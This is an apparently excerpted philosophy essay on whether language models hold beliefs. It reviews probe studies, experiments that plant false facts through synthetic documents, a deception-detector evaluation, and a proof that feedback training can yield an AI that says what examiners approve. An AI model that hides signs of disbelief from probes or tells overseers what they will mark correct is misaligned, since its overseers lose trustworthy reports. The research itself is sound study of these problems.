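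In later work, Butlin argued that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. A model might matter here because the obvious reason to go to the fridge is that there is milk in it. The planning robot stores something that corresponds to this, while the model-free robot's 0.9 records only that going there has led to reward.

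Someone who follows Millikan could reply that the milk is the model-free robot's reason too, since its past trips succeeded because there was milk. Those successes explain how the robot acquired its habit. But a person who acts for a reason can usually drop the plan when told that the reason no longer holds, and this robot can't.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, build their whole account of artificial agency around planners. They require that an agent's actions come from its beliefs and desires and follow rationally from its world model, and that an observer be able to trace those actions to its inner states. Their example is a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, where it may find cheese or get a shock. The probabilities it stores for the hidden state of the maze serve as its beliefs, and its preferences among possible observations serve as its desires. It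 can go left, go right or first visit a cue.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, with the shock in the other, and that cheese is worth 1 and a shock −1. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, while reading a reliable cue first is worth 1, so a planner will read the cue.

For representationalists, this planner is the clearest believer among the simpler machines. Its stored probabilities can be wrong, it can use them before it moves, and they would be just as useful for satisfying other desires. Interpretationists can disagree, because in such a small maze the rule "read the cue, then go where it points" predicts everything the agent does, so by Bennett's standard it has no beliefs. The same planner would meet that standard if it ran a hundred different errands in an office building. Interpretationists can count Block's lookup table as a believer because attributing beliefs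 to it predicts its behaviour, while representationalists deny that it has beliefs because it has no model.

Wilson and colleagues add that when such an agent behaves strangely, the fault is in its beliefs, preferences or model, because it always combines them properly. It can be badly informed, but unlike the woman, it can't go to the fridge despite knowing that the carton is empty. So a world model does not by itself make an agent capable of this kind of irrationality.

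### Looking for beliefs in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next in a text. Its makers first train it to predict existing text and then to give answers that people prefer. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that predicting text can teach a system about both actions and their results. For example, it has to predict an action to complete "She wanted milk, so she" and the result of one to complete "She opened the fridge and found". It may therefore acquire something like a world model without anyone designing one.

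Sceptics such as the computer scientist Murray Shanahan have argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection, for example, favoured leaving descendants, but it still produced people who track the truth about some things.

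Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look for beliefs inside the model. They thought its behaviour was too limited to go by, since nobody can pay it to bet honestly. (This reason has weakened now that language models carry out long tasks.) In their view, an inner state is more like a belief the better it meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: it mostly marks true sentences as true on subjects the model should know about. Otherwise it could not help explain the model's success.
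- Coherence: it gives the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the opposite verdict when someone inserts "not".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model relies on it when working out what to write.

Researchers usually read a model's inner states with a probe, a small separate program. The probe receives numbers from inside the model, but not the sentence the model is processing, and predicts whether that sentence is true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to do this well. Herrmann and Levinstein then tested the method on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had apparently detected something that only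 correlated with truth in the original sentences.

To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to alter that state and see what changes. The results were easy to check in the Othello experiments of 2022, because anyone can work out which moves are legal on an altered board. The effects of changing a belief are harder to predict, because they depend on what else the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain while shifting its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that state.

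Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tried a simpler version in 2023, altering what seemed to be a model's internal marks of truth while it judged whether statements were true. They also found that these marks could differ between positive and negative sentences about cities, which counts against uniformity. But Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for the researcher's convenience. A person whose brain marked beliefs about cities and numbers differently would still have both kinds of belief.

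### Planting false beliefs

A system can produce the right words or actions by reflex. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, but plays once it is let out. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. They suspect something similar of a language model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice.

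Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for more than reflexes by planting 24 false claims in a language model, one at a time, and testing how far each spread. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They used three methods:

1. They stated the claim persuasively in the prompt.
2. They edited the model's internal connections directly.
3. They trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents in which the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

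They then gave the model tasks that did not mention the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed, and had another model argue with it over four turns.

Direct editing worked badly throughout. Claims in the prompt affected how the model did the tasks, but it often abandoned them when challenged. It kept most of the claims from the documents, and sometimes argued for them to its opponent. In a separate test on a different model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

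The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model had learned from documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. It used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Lewis similarly used different beliefs about Nassau Street on different occasions. A representationalist can say that the model stored both laws and retrieved one at a time. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case of belief.

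Slocum and colleagues also used probes. An ordinary probe classified most of the planted claims as true, even those that came only from the prompt and that the model abandoned under pressure. So a probe can detect what looks like a belief even when the model doesn't hold it firmly.

In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 facts it already knew. They then trained a probe to pick out the false claims and tested it on subjects it had not seen. The probe missed all the false claims from documents about events after the model's original training, and three of the five about earlier events. It identified most of the rest. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the probe may have detected the peculiar style of the artificial documents.

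Training a new model for each claim is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one model to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about claims it had not seen in training, the model passed 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. It still abandoned its beliefs under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

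Sutradhar and Roger also translated activity in the middle of the network into words and counted those like "false" and "wrong". These words came up often when the original model received a false claim, but in the trained model they came up no more often for false claims than for true ones.

The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt. Its scores rose, but they warn that the training made the scores harder to trust, because the model may just have learned to stop showing the signs of disbelief they were counting.

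### What models say and what they choose

People's stated beliefs usually help predict what they do. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for language models on four medical tasks. They asked a model how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They ran each task's 200 cases five times.

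Unlike Savage's theorem, their method does not require choices to be perfectly consistent. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of illness for each of two patients but diagnoses only the one who is ill. If this happens regularly, its decisions must depend on information that the stated probability leaves out. So once an observer knows the stated probability, also knowing the decision should not help predict who is ill.

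The decision carried further information in all 16 combinations of task and model. Knowing the decision reduced the observer's prediction error by about 5% or 6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout, though some of these averages are imprecise. The stated probabilities were therefore fair but incomplete summaries, and they were better for the stronger models. Yamin and colleagues add that even a perfect result would not prove sincerity, because a skilled liar could produce one.

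*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the probabilities a model gave for making various choices differed from those implied by its actual choices, though people can't state the exact strength of their preferences either.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one hidden number could account for a language model's answers to many different questions. They used 500 patients who might need a test for kidney disease, 500 situations from Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a secret werewolf, and 500 comparisons from social-science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about what to do.

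They assumed that in each case the model has a degree of belief z between 0 and 1, and that the chance p of a "yes" to a practical question satisfies L(p) = a + b × L(z). Here L(x) stands for log(x/(1 − x)), and a and b are fixed for each question, with b positive so that a higher degree of belief makes "yes" more likely. They inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

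For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best of these models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The weaker models also changed their decisions when the same problem was worded differently. One bet wins two points if a player is the werewolf and loses one if not. If p is the probability that the player is the werewolf, the bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above one third. An instruction to act when the probability is above one third is equivalent, but weaker models often bet only at a higher probability. The strongest model hardly did this.

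This is good evidence by an interpretationist's standard, because a short hypothesis predicts a wide range of answers, including answers to kinds of question that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit it. But the evidence covers only single decisions about yes-or-no matters.

### Whose beliefs they are

When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it answered as Qwen, and they found Gemini very hard to convince otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think being told it was Qwen changed what Gemini believed about itself.

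Another prompt cast Gemini as a Secret Service agent hiding a possible security breach from the President. Gemini wrote a scene in which it snapped to attention and swore that the documents were safe. When told after prompts like this that it could stop role-playing, it almost always returned to its usual identity. So a prompt may change what a model believes or just give it a part to play, and what the model says at the time may not show which.

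It is also unclear what the believer is. It might be the trained network, which stays the same across conversations, or the network as it runs in a single conversation, or a character it plays. Smolin and Wilder tested the first two possibilities by having a model reason about the same case five separate times and asking it for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in its answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict those given after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same piece did.

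A person also changes her mind as she thinks, but she can't reach opposite conclusions in two conversations at once. If the network is the believer, it may believe at the same moment that a player is the werewolf and that he isn't. If each conversation has its own believer, most of them don't last long.

A representationalist could divide the beliefs between the network and the character. The claim about cakes is stored in the network and affects every conversation, whereas "I am Qwen" lasts only while the prompt is present. An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to whichever candidate makes prediction easiest, and may choose differently for different purposes. Brandom's view is harder to apply, because it expects speakers to answer for their claims later, and a character that vanishes when the user says "stop" can't do that.

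### Prediction or an inner causal model

Smolin and Wilder follow Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 summary of interpretationism and attribute beliefs because doing so helps with prediction. Bellot and colleagues instead define an AI's belief as any probability statement that follows from its internal causal model, for example that a treatment has an 80% chance of working.

Bellot and colleagues use the causal model only to describe what guides the AI's behaviour. They make no claim about its actual machinery, even though their definition sounds like representationalism. Their definition differs most from Dennett's when several models fit everything an AI has done. Dennett would say there may be no further fact about what it believes. On the causal definition, the AI has one of these models, even if no observer can tell which.

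Bellot and colleagues calculate how much an observer can still infer. When a drug has fixed the new patients' blood pressure, the medical AI may believe that the second treatment is anywhere from 40 percentage points less likely to work than the first to 80 points more likely, a range of 120 points. In general the range is 2(1 − q), where q is the share of earlier patients who had that blood pressure. Here q was 0.4. If it had been 0.9, the range would have been only 20 points, and the observer might have been able to tell which treatment the AI would choose.

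They also prove that an AI's behaviour alone isn't enough to determine whether it believes its own decisions are fair or harmful. Such beliefs concern what would have happened in different circumstances, and causal models can differ on that even when they predict all the same observations.

Asking the AI does not remove the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and wind, but they have no measurements of sunshine. The AI might always report its own best guess, or it might always give the answer its developers would mark as correct. As long as the developers mark correctly, both strategies produce the same answers in training and receive the same rewards.

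If the wind gauge jams at zero and the developers still trust it, the honest AI would say it is probably windy, and the other would say there is no wind. Friedl and colleagues prove that training based only on feedback about behaviour cannot be guaranteed to produce the honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof does not rule out honest AI, or methods of producing it that examine the AI's internal workings.

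Interpretationists can accept this proof, because the two AIs would behave differently once the gauge jammed. The proof does undermine the habit of trusting a machine's statements about what it believes. Sincere speech is among the best evidence of what people believe, but a machine, unlike most people, may have been trained to say whatever an examiner will approve.

### Whether to treat the machines as agents

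List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we already have good reason to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. If we can explain a system's behaviour well only by attributing such states to it, that is evidence that it has them. List treats this explanatory success only as evidence of the states, whereas Dennett sometimes suggested that it makes them exist. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself.

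List considers the objection that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", a term Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for a system that only strings words together by their statistics. Another objection is that a model's inconsistent answers to different users might suggest it has no stable beliefs. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, List replies that accurate beliefs could help a model predict words, so experiments are needed to find out whether it has them.

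The other objection is that talk of agency is only convenient shorthand, and the machine is really just running an algorithm. List answers that a person is also a mass of firing neurons, yet we still say she votes for reasons, because her reasons explain her vote better than a description of her neurons would.

A sceptic can accept that a low-level description doesn't exclude a high-level one and still resist List's conclusion. A language model has learned to continue text written by people who had beliefs, so attributing beliefs to the model would make its output easier to predict even if it had none. Davidson's observer could similarly predict the missile's behaviour by attributing to it a desire that belonged to its designers. Smolin and Wilder concede that someone could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

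The experiments with planted claims make this reply less convincing. No human author believed that cakes bake at 450°F, yet the model applied the claim in computer code and budgets. The sceptic could say the model was imitating what people would write if they believed this. But a system that can work out what such people would write, do and argue in unfamiliar situations already uses the claim in most of the ways a believer would. It may still be playing a part rather than holding a settled view of its own.

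Davidson's view is also harder to apply to language models than to the simpler robots. A language model can say that it was wrong and explain what a false belief is. But Davidson's triangulation requires it to respond to the same things as the people it talks to, and a model that has only received text may not. The milk-fetching robot has a better claim to meeting this requirement, because if it reports that there is milk in the fridge, both it and the woman can look.

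Whether artificial agents have beliefs matters outside philosophy because some writers base moral status on having beliefs and desires. To have moral status is to matter morally for one's own sake, and these writers reason that things can go well or badly for anything that wants something. Desires are at least as important as beliefs to this argument, but most recent experiments on language models have tested only beliefs. Other philosophers think that only beings that can feel have moral status, so a machine could have beliefs and still lack it.

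People often regard free will as a precondition for moral responsibility, and List holds that an intentional agent has free will if it also has alternatives to choose from and control over its actions. But if a language model's beliefs and aims belong only to a single conversation, there may be nobody left to hold responsible once it ends.
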